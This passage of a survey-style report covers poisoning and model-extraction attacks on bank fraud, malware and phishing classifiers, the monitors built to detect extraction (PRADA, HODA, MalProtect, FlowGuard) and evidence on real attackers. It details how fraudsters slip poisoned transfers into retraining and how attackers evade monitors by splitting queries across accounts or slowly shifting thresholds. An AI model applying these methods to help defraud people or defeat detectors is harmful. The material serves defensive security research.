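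The target detectors trained on 475,767 transfers from 2014 and 2015, and the oracle on 588,211 from 2012 and 2013. About 1% of the transfers in each dataset were frauds, nearly all of them artificial, because the bank's records contained few real ones. The detectors retrained every one or two weeks and gave newer transfers more weight, so a year-old transfer counted 14% as much as a new one. The weighting helps a model keep up with customers' changing habits, but it also gives recent poisoned transfers more influence.

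The fraudster had one of three levels of knowledge:

- With no knowledge, they had only some of the victims' past transfers and the older dataset.
- With partial knowledge, they also knew the detector's features and how often it retrained.
- With full knowledge, they knew everything, including the model and its training data, so the oracle was an exact copy of the detector.

Each attack lasted two months and had 30 victims. The table shows the results for the greediest of three strategies, averaged over three runs, against detectors that retrained every two weeks. XGBoost is a tree ensemble, and the "active learning" system combines a random forest with a neural network that detects unusual transfers. "Victims protected" is the share of victims whose accounts the bank froze during the attack when the fraudster had no knowledge.

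| Detector | Honest transfers flagged | Victims protected | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57% | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 60% | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 70% | €238,913 | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 71% | €264,530 | €468,046 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 91% | €65,107 | €347,093 |
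| Active learning | 9.4% | 84% | €62,549 | €279,612 |

The two detectors that lost least to a fraudster who knew nothing about them also flagged the most honest transfers. Their apparent resistance may therefore be partly due to stricter thresholds rather than the type of model. Few banks could investigate 5% of their honest transfers, let alone 9%, and a threshold that flagged fewer would probably have let more frauds through.

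### The value of a good copy

The oracle is a surrogate model that the fraudster trains on similar data instead of the target's answers. When the fraudster had no knowledge or partial knowledge of the bank's detector, the oracle rejected about nine in ten of the transfers the fraudster designed. The bank's detector then accepted between 49% and 83% of the transfers the oracle had passed, depending on the detector and strategy.

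With full knowledge, the fraudster had a perfect copy of the bank's model and sent only transfers that the copy had accepted, so the bank never caught one. Against the random forest, the greedy fraudster stole more than five times as much as with no knowledge. Someone who extracted a bank's model could therefore use the copy to choose transfers that poison the detector as well as to evade it.

Partial knowledge did not consistently help the fraudster. With it, the most a fraudster stole from the random forest rose from €65,107 to €105,473, but the results against XGBoost hardly changed. Keeping the feature list and retraining schedule secret may therefore give a bank little protection. The fraudster with no knowledge assumed that the bank retrained every two weeks. That guess was correct in the results above, but Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference when the bank retrained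 weekly.

The term "no knowledge" understates what this fraudster had, which included hundreds of thousands of real transfers from the same bank. The researchers acknowledge that banks don't publish such data and say they didn't test an oracle trained on another bank's customers.

### How much of the theft was due to poisoning?

An accepted fraud immediately becomes part of the customer's history. This affects later decisions because the detector uses that history to calculate features such as the average of recent transfers. The fraud poisons the trained model only at the next retraining, when it changes the model that the bank uses for all its customers.

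When the fraudster had no knowledge of the detector, the stolen sums grew by an average of 21–128% a week. The researchers attribute this growth to the detector adapting to the fraudster's payments as it retrained. But the fraudster also planned to raise the amounts after every successful round, so the sums could have grown even if the model had stayed the same. The study doesn't separate the two effects, because it has no comparison with a detector that never retrained.

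The attacks also used very little poison. The published rates imply that a fraudster with partial or no knowledge got roughly 55 to 114 transfers into a dataset of about 476,000, or at most 0.024%. The malware backdoors that worked with the least poison needed about 0.1%. But the transfer dataset contained only about 4,850 labelled frauds, so a hundred mislabelled frauds could matter more than their share of the whole dataset suggests.

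Retraining twice as often increased the bank's losses only when a fully informed fraudster attacked the neural network. Under weekly retraining, that fraudster stole between €728,843 and €913,697, almost double the usual amount. If retraining caused most of the damage, losses might be expected to rise in the other cases too. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a patient fraudster can keep stealing from a detector that learns from accepted payments, but weaker evidence that retraining the model makes this possible.

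### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence based on what the fraudster can't imitate. The fraudster can copy the victim's typical amounts and payment times, but usually has to send the money to a different account and connect from a different device.

Before each retraining, the bank takes some recent honest transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and replaces details such as the recipient and the IP address. It runs these artificial frauds through a newly trained model and selects those the model accepts. It then replaces the original transfers in the training data with the selected frauds, labeled "fraud", and trains the model again. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples designed to fool it.

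Against a greedy fraudster with no knowledge, the defence cut the losses by the following amounts:

| Detector | Stolen without the defence | Stolen with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | 91% |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | 45% |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | 85% |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | 100% |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | 93% |
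| Active learning | €62,549 | €54,517 | 13% |

XGBoost stopped the theft completely in four of the six combinations of strategy and limited knowledge. The active learning system was the exception, and its losses rose by 32% in one case. The defence reduced losses by 18–84% against a fraudster who had full knowledge and also knew about the defence.

The defence mostly works by catching the first fraud against each victim, and it is less effective after one gets through. It also increased false positives by 13–83%, depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 honest transfers would wrongly flag roughly 670 to 4,100 more.

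Filters that look for unusual training examples caught some of the malware backdoors but brought no consistent benefit here, because fraudsters make these payments resemble the victim's own. A standard version of adversarial training, developed for images, reduced the neural network's average losses by only 4–6% when the fraudster had partial or full knowledge, and increased them by 13% when the fraudster had none.

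The same team designed the attack, the defence and most of the ordinary frauds, and assumed that the defender knew the general method of attack. A fraudster who redirected a victim's own transfers from the victim's device would leave fewer of the differences the defence relies on.

### Larger thefts in the Milan theses

Francesco Monti, who co-wrote the study, first described the attack in a thesis, and students at the university have since extended it. In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), Ventura built the oracle from several models instead of one and let the fraudster change the recipient and connection details when the oracle rejected a transfer. One such attack with partial knowledge stole €1.36 million, about two thirds of what an attacker with a perfect copy of the same detector stole.

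Ventura also tested raising only the amounts or only the number of transfers. Raising only the amounts generally worked better. In one comparison, the fraudster stole €2.05 million this way and the bank detected one attack, whereas by raising both the fraudster stole €2.32 million and the bank detected five. Transfers abroad were much harder to get accepted. When a fraudster with no knowledge raised both the amounts and the number of transfers, the support vector machine accepted no foreign frauds and logistic regression accepted almost none.

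Romeo's thesis, from the same year, reports an attack that stole up to 84 times as much as the earlier one but was easier to detect. The earlier attack probably stole very little in the case that produced this ratio.

*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2022–23) compared nine methods of designing frauds against five detectors. Some methods use only the oracle's decisions, while others calculate which changes would lower its fraud score fastest. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector, the first group generally yielded far more stolen money. Against XGBoost, for example, Monti's original method yielded €3.81 million with the greedy strategy, compared with €1.07 million for the best method in the second group. But the bank caught fewer of the second group's frauds, and none when it used a random forest. Biarese attributes the smaller thefts to a less accurate oracle.

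The theses contradict the published study on which detectors are safest. In the study, a greedy fraudster with no knowledge stole four times as much from the neural network as from the random forest. When Biarese tested Monti's method under the same conditions, the random forest lost €3.77 million and the neural network €158,959. The support vector machine, which lost most in the study, lost far less than the random forest in both Ventura's and Biarese's tests. A bank therefore can't conclude from this work that one type of model resists poisoning better than another. The choice of features, settings and artificial frauds seems to matter at least as much as the type of model, and Ventura says a different way of generating frauds would probably have produced very different results.

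### Customers who never complain

In the published simulation, only the detector can stop a fraud. No victim checks their balance, calls the bank or disputes a transfer for two months. This is a large omission, since the €349,876 stolen in the attack on the support vector machine is almost €12,000 per victim. In the most lucrative of Ventura's no-knowledge attacks, the fraudster took €4.81 million from at most 15 customers, or more than €320,000 each, which some of them would surely have noticed.

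Customer disputes would also change which strategy works best. Greedy fraudsters usually stole more in the published study, but customers are most likely to report large missing sums. A real fraudster would have more reason to steal small amounts, which would make the attack slower and less profitable. It could still work for a while, because fraud labels often arrive weeks late and the detectors in the study retrained every week or two.

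The simulation is also too favourable to the bank because it assumes that every fraud the detector flags leads to a frozen account. On ordinary test data, the detectors raised about four to eight false alarms for every fraud they caught. An analyst working through those alerts could easily approve a fraudulent transfer that looks like the customer's usual spending. Approval would end the investigation and might also confirm the wrong label.

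The simulation also sends the fraudulent transfers to random accounts, so the fraudster never faces the difficulty of cashing out that He and Loh describe.

### Orders paid for as poison

A fraudster can also poison a shop's detector with orders they pay for. In April 2021, the security company F-Secure described how this might work for a model that predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. The fraudster places and pays for several orders using the name, address and other details they plan to use later. After the shop retrains its model on these orders, the fraudster places similar ones and doesn't pay.

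This customer largely controls the label, since they can make an order count as legitimate by paying for it or as fraudulent by leaving it unpaid. F-Secure also suggested paying late, so that an order first recorded as fraudulent is changed to legitimate, or persuading customer support to correct a supposed mistake.

The shop was an illustration. The experiment used 200 artificial data points with two features each, and the attacker could calculate the most damaging points to add, as Biggio and colleagues had done for support vector machines. The attacker needed to add 21 points to change a logistic regression model's classification of one chosen point, and 12 to change a support vector machine's. In NIST's terms this is targeted poisoning because it has no trigger, though F-Secure calls it a backdoor.

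Damaging the whole model took far more poisoned data. In *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, which F-Secure wrote and Help Net Security published, the attacker added 100 points to a training set of 200. The support vector machine's accuracy fell from 95% to 81.5%. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 56%, or to 53% according to F-Secure's own blog post, compared with about 50% for guessing.

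F-Secure concluded that simple models are easier to damage overall, while complex ones are easier to poison on a chosen case because they can learn exceptions. This is plausible, but the evidence is only two models and one tiny dataset. The numbers also don't transfer directly to a shop. Twelve points were 6% of the training set, which would be 60,000 orders for a shop with a million on record. A real attacker might need far fewer, since they only have to outweigh the orders that resemble their own.

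### False labels from merchants

A dishonest merchant could poison a fraud model without getting a suspicious payment past it. If the payment company trains the model on merchants' reports, the merchant could report honest payments as fraud, which would teach the model to block good customers, much as the poisoned spam filter learned to block good mail. The merchant could also refund a fraudulent payment before the cardholder disputes it, so that no chargeback marks it as fraud.

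None of the experiments above includes such a merchant. The late payments and appeals to customer support that F-Secure describes are the closest match, but they come from buyers, and the company didn't test them on a real shop. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites a 2025 study that randomly changed labels in insurance fraud data. Such a test can measure how well a model tolerates wrong labels, but not whether a merchant could get wrong labels into a payment company's training data.

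A merchant's influence would depend on how much of the data it supplies and whether the company checks the merchant's fraud reports against the banks' records. The company could compare each merchant's reports with later chargebacks and give less weight to merchants whose reports are often wrong.

### Groups of fake accounts

Some fraud detectors examine graphs that link accounts, reviews or insurance claims with something in common. A fraudster can attack such a detector by changing the links. *BinarizedAttack* (2021) treats this as the same two-level problem as poisoning a support vector machine. The attack helped chosen accounts evade a detector called OddBall, and also worked against detectors it wasn't designed for.

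*From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022) describes a possible attack on the records an analyst collects to build the graph. The attacker tampers with these records to add or remove a limited number of connections. The paper assumes the attacker knows the entire graph, but an outsider can't normally see a bank's network of customers and payments.

Adding fake accounts is more practical than changing existing records. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated gangs that add fake members to make their existing frauds look harmless. The detectors had already been trained, so this is evasion. It could become poisoning if a bank later retrained on a graph that still contained the fake members, but the researchers didn't test that.

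The gang designed its additions using a simple surrogate, then attacked three detectors built for fraud. The table shows the share of the gang's frauds that each detector missed before and after the attack:

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Online reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Medical insurance | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

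The attack worked better for larger gangs. On the fake news data, it raised PC-GNN's miss rate from 54% to 62% for the smallest gangs and from 61% to 98% for the largest. It was much weaker on the medical insurance data, the closest of the three datasets to payment fraud, even though the gang could add proportionally more fake claims there. The attacker also knew the original graph and some of its labels.

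Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors should look at how suspicious accounts form groups instead of judging each account separately. He and Loh developed a similar method at Grab that groups customers by the recipient they pay. It doesn't learn from labels, so a fraudster can't corrupt it with undisputed payments, and it still worked in one case with only about 10% of the labels available.

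## Detecting and limiting extraction queries, 2016 to 2026

Filtering training data can help protect a model from poisoning but not from extraction, which doesn't touch that data. Defences against extraction have to limit the model's answers, limit queries or identify suspicious users. Researchers have proposed many such defences since 2016, but have tested most of them only on image classifiers. Most also disadvantage honest users in some way.

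### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to return less information with each prediction. Rounding the scores barely protected the invented fraud model, so the next step is to return only a hard label. Antivirus products already do this with little loss to their users, who mainly want to know whether a file is safe. Merchants would lose more, because they use fraud scores to set their own thresholds and choose which orders to review.

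The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to return only hard labels, without probabilities, to limit extraction. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied neural networks that recognised handwritten digits and traffic signs. Withholding the probabilities barely changed how often the copies agreed with the targets, but it made images altered to fool a copy less likely to also fool its target.

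Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, found that withholding probabilities had a much larger effect for classifiers of small photographs. With 50,000 queries, their best copy of a 10-class model agreed with the original on 81% of test images when the original returned probabilities and 72% when it returned only labels. For a 100-class model, agreement fell from 65% to 35%. A fraud or malware classifier has only one score to withhold, so it might gain less. Tramèr and colleagues needed about twenty times as many queries to copy a logistic regression model without its scores as with them, but still fewer than a thousand.

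A service can also withhold part of its explanations, such as the range edges that LIME reports, but an attacker can calculate similar edges, as Magara and colleagues' attack on tabular data, CUTPURSE, does. CUTPURSE also spreads its queries widely and locates the decision boundary by searching between pairs of inputs that received different answers.

On models with continuous features, CUTPURSE's copies agreed with their targets 16.3 percentage points more often than copies made by an earlier attack that had lost access to the edges, and 7 points more often than copies the earlier attack made with the edges. But the attacker still received full probabilities and knew the type of model, so the experiment doesn't show what also hiding the probabilities would have achieved.

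### Caps and charges

A query cap limits how many queries a service answers for each user. It works best when an attack needs far more queries than an honest customer sends. *D-ADD* (2025) puts the number needed for a good copy of an image classifier at 6 million for one well-known method and 20 million for methods that start without any data. But Rigaki and Garcia used only 4,000 queries per antivirus product, and a busy shop could normally send that many payments to a fraud-scoring service.

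Charging for queries has a similar weakness, since 4,000 fraud scores cost only $20 at MaxMind's prices. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a defense by Dziedzic and colleagues in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. A one-second puzzle would add a little over an hour to a 4,000-query attack, but it would also make every buyer at a checkout wait an extra second. Giving harder puzzles to suspicious users would be fairer, but the service would first have to identify those users.

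### Altered answers

A service can answer a suspicious query incorrectly, rather than refuse it, to spoil the attacker's training data. Zhao and colleagues describe one method that returns incorrect predictions for inputs unlike the model's training data, because honest users rarely send such inputs. Other methods add noise to the probabilities. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) point out that adding noise can't protect a detector that returns only hard labels.

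A service that returns only hard labels has to return the wrong class to mislead an attacker. Juuti and colleagues suggest giving a suspected attacker the second or third most likely class, which can look like an ordinary mistake when there are dozens of classes. A fraud detector has only two, so a false answer means either accepting a payment it classified as fraud or declining one that may come from an honest buyer. A malware scanner can more safely label a suspected attacker's files malicious, but a developer suspected by mistake would see harmless programs flagged.

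### Measuring distances between queries

To alter answers or block users selectively, a service needs a way to recognise extraction. PRADA, the monitor that Juuti and colleagues designed, examines how each client's queries relate to one another:

1. When a query arrives, the target model assigns it a class. PRADA finds the client's most similar stored query in the same class and records the distance between the two.
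2. It stores the new query for later comparisons if this distance is not unusually small. Leaving out near-duplicates saves memory.
3. After recording more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and measures how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
4. It raises an alarm if the fit is worse than a chosen threshold.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

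W = (Σ a_i · d_(i))² / Σ (d_i − m)²

Here d_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, m is the average distance, and the a_i are fixed constants. W is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve, as they tend to for ordinary queries because these vary naturally. Papernot and colleagues' substitute training makes each new query by shifting an old one by a fixed step, so many distances are nearly equal and W falls.

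On the digit classifier, PRADA detected substitute training after 120 queries and one of Juuti and colleagues' own attacks after 130. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that began with 5,000 random images. It raised no false alarms on the simulated honest clients.

The traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. PRADA detected an attack that used larger steps only after the researchers made the threshold stricter. The stricter threshold caused many false alarms when a simulated car approached a sign and sent a series of pictures of it. A software developer who scans each new version of a program might cause similar false alarms.

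An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. The researchers estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. They found it hard to construct suitable dummy images, so the actual number could be higher.

PRADA may not detect an attacker who sends only ordinary inputs. Rigaki and Garcia's queries were real files, so the distances between them would not have had the artificial spikes that PRADA checks for.

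### Counting hard examples

HODA can detect some attacks that use unaltered inputs. A neural network trains in repeated passes over its data, and its answers for typical inputs usually stop changing early. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues save 5 or 11 versions of the target during training and run every query through all of them. A query's hardness is the number of the first version after which the answer no longer changes.

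Suppose that five saved versions of a malware classifier, numbered 0 to 4, label a file benign, malicious, benign, benign and benign. The answer settles at version 2, so the file's hardness is 2. HODA counts how many of a user's queries fall at each level and compares the result with the pattern for normal inputs:

distance = 1 − cov(N, U) / (σ_N · σ_U)

N lists the share of normal inputs at each level, and U lists the share of the user's queries at each level. Cov(N, U) is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, and σ_N and σ_U are their standard deviations. The distance ranges from 0, for identical patterns, to 2. HODA raises an alarm if the distance exceeds the largest one found in 40,000 random batches of normal inputs.

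The researchers simulated 10,000 honest users and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks. Two attacks altered a small set of images step by step, and two sent unaltered photographs from other public collections. The table shows how many attackers each monitor caught on the 10-class model. VarDetect is an earlier monitor that compares compressed versions of a user's queries with those of normal queries.

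| Monitor | Queries per user | Attackers caught, altered images | Attackers caught, unaltered photographs | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% | 0.05% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 1–17% | 0.15% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 74–100% | 0.13% |
| HODA, 5 versions | 100 | 100% | 94% | 0.01% |
| HODA, 11 versions | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

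Even a false alarm rate of 0.02% would mean 200 wrongly flagged users in a service with a million. The real number would probably be higher, because the simulated honest users sent random images from the target's own dataset. A software company that scans only its own unusual programs, for example, would submit files that don't resemble a random sample of all files.

An attacker can hide by mixing in normal inputs. If these make up 90% of the queries, the attack needs ten times as many queries in total. HODA still detected most such attackers after monitoring more of their queries, up to 4,000. The exception was at the 90% level, where it often missed attacks that used unaltered photographs against the 10-class model.

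All these tests used images. A malware author could make extraction much harder for HODA to detect by querying the classifier with some of the many ordinary files in public collections, which would look like normal queries and still be useful for training a copy. But a copy trained on typical files might miss the unusual cases that matter for evasion.

### Combining several signs of an attack

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, designed a monitor for malware detectors and compared it with earlier monitors on malware data. Their detectors represent a program as a list of ones and zeros that records which features it has, such as particular requests to the operating system. MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users in one history, so an attacker can't hide simply by opening more accounts. It calculates six scores for each new query:

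- One score is high if the query closely resembles an earlier one.
- One is high if the query shares unusually many features with an earlier one. An attacker can add features to make two versions look different, but can't remove everything that makes the malware work.
- Two are high if the query has unusually many features, compared with the training data or with recent queries.
- Two are high if an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, does so unusually badly. Again, one comparison is with the training data and the other with recent queries.

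The first score, for example, is:

similarity score = (average distance in the training data − distance to the nearest earlier query) / average distance in the training data

If programs in the training set differ from each other in 50 features on average, and the new query differs from an earlier one in only 5, the score is 0.9. A small model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary use then combines the six scores. If it predicts an attack, MalProtect returns "malware" without running the detector.

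Rashid and Such attacked six detectors with repeatedly altered malware from two Android datasets and one Windows dataset. The attacker had the detectors' training data. Without a monitor, the average evasion rate across the six detectors peaked at between 84% and 94%, depending on the dataset. The MalProtect monitor reduced this peak to between 5% and 13%, and detected attacks after about two to six queries.

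PRADA did much worse, with average evasion rates of 47% and 62% on the Android datasets and 19% on the Windows one. It also flagged many harmless queries, so its good results on images did not carry over to malware. MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the detector it was protecting.

MalProtect also resisted an attacker who knew its full design and both added and removed malware features. But Rashid and Such acknowledge that a patient attacker might space out the queries so that earlier ones are no longer in the query history. On a service that receives 100 files a second, a history of 10,000 queries covers less than two minutes.

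These results concern evasion by direct queries, where the attacker typically submits many versions of the same program. Someone copying a detector may instead send thousands of unrelated files, which would leave little for MalProtect's similarity scores to detect. The most influential score, the autoencoder's comparison with the training data, would also stay low if the files were ordinary. Rashid and Such expected basic rate limits to make copying less practical, but did not test this.

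### Queries spread over many accounts

PRADA and HODA judge each user separately, so an attacker can defeat them by splitting queries among enough accounts. Schwarzer and colleagues found that PRADA's detection rate fell from about 84% to zero when they spread an attack over 100 clients. Each client sent only two of the 200 attack queries, and PRADA does not start testing until a client has sent more than 100, so it could not have detected the attack. An attacker with 4,000 queries could avoid testing by using 40 accounts. *D-ADD* notes that providers often limit how many accounts each person can open, which would make splitting queries harder.

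Schwarzer and colleagues' own monitor, FlowGuard, ignores which account sent a query. It learns what legitimate inputs look like and blocks any query it rates as too unlikely. It caught 96.5% of the queries from one attack and all from another, however many accounts sent them. But it also blocked 17% of legitimate queries, a rate that would block 170,000 of every million honest payments. The researchers designed it for network intrusion detectors but tested it only on photographs, in a single run per condition and against attacks that generate artificial inputs.

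Monitors can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried this on real chatbot conversations, adding 50 attacking accounts that were no busier than ordinary ones. The monitor looked for accounts whose topics were unusual in the same way during the same week, then compared the most coordinated group with those from past weeks.

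This method caught simple attacks in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none. When half of the attackers' queries were ordinary, only one of the three main versions of the group monitor still worked reliably, catching the attack in 50–96% of weeks.

The attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low. The monitor also flagged honest customers who were testing the chatbot from several accounts, because their queries were coordinated too.

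Attackers could also poison the monitor by increasing their activity slowly, so that it set its thresholds using weeks that already contained the attack. This cut the best version's detection rate from 98% to 32% and the other two versions' rates almost to zero.

Khilar also doubts that a monitor could detect accounts that pass on real people's requests. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported one such operation, which sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. A merchant who copies a fraud model using scores from genuine sales is similarly hard to detect. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that PRADA and a similar monitor, SEAT, assume that an account sends either only legitimate requests or only attack requests.

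Besides queries, payment companies can use cards, devices and bank accounts that may connect apparently separate users. In Khilar's experiments, a provider that already knew 30% of the attacking accounts could find 96–100% of all attacking accounts from their queries. That result assumed ideal thresholds and a known number of attackers.

### Offline scanners and checkout pages

A vendor can't use its servers to monitor or cap queries to an antivirus engine that runs offline on the attacker's own computer. It therefore can't identify which users are attacking and give them altered answers. Juuti and colleagues suggest running PRADA on the user's device, with special hardware to protect the model from the device's owner. An ordinary scanner in a virtual machine has no such protection, and an attacker could erase the monitor's records by restoring the machine to an earlier state.

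The vendor could keep the model in the cloud, but users would lose its protection when offline and would have to send the vendor information about their files.

A checkout page is always connected, but it has to respond while the buyer waits. MalProtect took up to 0.4–0.6 seconds per query to search its history of 10,000 queries, and search time grows in proportion to the size of that history. At that rate, searching a million stored payments would take up to 40–60 seconds, although faster hardware would reduce this. HODA's own calculation takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with almost half a second for PRADA after 500 queries. However, HODA must also run 5 or 11 versions of the model.

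A payment company could run a slow monitor after the sale and use the result to block later attempts, but the attacker would still have the answer to the first query. Even refusing a suspicious payment gives an answer, because the buyer sees a decline.

### Watermarks and private copies

In watermarking, the owner makes the model give unusual answers to certain secret inputs. A surrogate trained on the model's answers may learn these too, so the owner can test a suspected copy by sending it those inputs. This doesn't depend on catching the extraction queries. Wang and Luan note that watermarking helps an owner prove that a model is a copy but doesn't prevent the copying.

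Suppose a malware detector deliberately gives wrong labels to 100 secret files. An independently trained detector that misclassifies 2% of such files would give about two of the same wrong labels. If a rival's product gave 60 of them, the overlap would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

Thieves may try to remove the watermark by training the copy further. Zhao and colleagues describe two designs meant to make this harder. Entangled watermarking trains the model on ordinary and watermarked data together, so that removing the watermark also damages the copy's performance. DAWN updates the watermark in response to queries from possible attackers. Fingerprinting, a related technique, identifies copies by characteristic features of the original's decision boundary.

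All these methods require the owner to find and query the copy. The owner can do this if the thief sells the copy as a product or offers it through a prediction API. But a malware author who uses the copy to plan evasion can keep it on their own computer, where the antivirus company can't test it and may never learn that it exists.

Watermarks can also make a security classifier less safe. If the secret inputs include malware labelled harmless, the owner has planted a weakness much like a backdoor. A faithful copy would reproduce that weakness, and a malware author might find it while testing files in private. Labelling harmless files as malicious avoids this danger but causes false alarms if customers have similar files.

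## What criminals have been seen to do

Researchers carried out nearly all the extraction and poisoning attacks described so far. Criminals test security filters and look for ways around them, but there is much less evidence that they copy the models or deliberately corrupt the training data.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that simple tactics are usually enough. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would move a model's score fastest, and attackers who use one usually calculate it on the model itself or on a surrogate. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, real attackers rarely do this, so security companies have not prioritised defences against such methods.

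### Blurred logos and missing names

In slides for a talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident in which anyone had used gradients. They then obtained data from a commercial phishing detector. Some detectors check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's site, and Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) note in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that some security companies had begun to use this approach.

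In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have known for decades.

According to MITRE's record of the case, AML.CS0032, the phishers changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred the logo 23 times, cropped it 20 times and left the name out 16 times. The changes to logos fooled the model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the product still flagged the sites.

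This is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but it can't rule out more sophisticated methods. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If a phisher had used an accurate copy of the detector to design a page, the detector might have passed it with high confidence, and no expert would have looked at it. A blurred logo also doesn't show whether the phisher guessed or first tested many versions on a copy. Near the end of their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

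### What an attack costs

One economic argument is that attackers choose the method that achieves their goal with the least effort. Researchers usually measure that effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

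Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject, while Rigaki and Garcia used 4,000 queries to collect the labels for one surrogate model of an antivirus product. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the targets were different, but a skilled person who needs to get only a few pages past a classifier may well finish before someone else has enough data to train a surrogate.

Academic papers mostly ignore what criminals have been seen to do. Of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 as research on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Seventy-eight considered only deep learning, although many fraud and malware classifiers are tree ensembles.

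Commercial products also have more parts than the models in most experiments. Facebook's spam detection system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop attacks that need many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which action led to which answer. A copy of one model would help the spammer with only one layer. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, though in practice the models are parts of larger systems.

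*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It considers blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack, because they need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. One of its reasons is that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query an intrusion detector. That reason doesn't apply to malware scanners or checkout pages, which anyone can query.

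### When a copy would be worth making

A copy of a classifier may be useful even to an attacker who doesn't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the one that works best. This takes many attempts, which a copy allows the attacker to make in private. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of attacks on Google's services, gives spam filters as an example of models that someone might steal to optimise attacks against them.

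A copy of a classifier is most useful when the classifier's owner logs or limits queries, as cloud scanning services and payment companies can. It adds little if the attacker can test files on an offline product, or if a public model works about as well, as in Rigaki and Garcia's experiments. Fraudsters have fewer alternatives, because no public model of a payment company's detector exists and every test at a checkout leaves a record. But they also have the most trouble collecting data for a copy.

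Defenders of the research can also argue that successful attacks are the least likely to become public, since neither the attacker nor the vendor has much reason to announce that a model was copied. An empty incident database is therefore not proof of safety. But the same argument would apply to any secret attack, so it gives no reason to think that copying is common.

### Incidents and exercises in MITRE's catalogue

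The July 2026 version of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has 68 case studies. MITRE labels 18 of them incidents and 50 exercises. An incident isn't necessarily a crime. In one, outside researchers discovered that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had left its code repository open to anyone who registered.

To find out how many of the 68 bear on this subject, one can count a case if it meets two conditions:

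- The target was a filter for malware, fraud, spam or phishing.
- The attacker trained a copy on the filter's answers or poisoned its training data.

Only one of the three relevant cases was a real incident. Someone uploaded mutated ransomware to VirusTotal, and the claim that this was poisoning is an inference that nobody has confirmed. The other two were exercises, in which Proofpoint's email filter was copied and Kaspersky attacked its own malware model. None of the three involved a fraud detector.

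The number of cases depends somewhat on what counts as copying a model. Skylight's work on Cylance doesn't qualify because the researchers ran the original model rather than training a copy. Accepting any stand-in model would add a fourth case, also an exercise, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a detector on data similar to its own product's training data and then evaded it.

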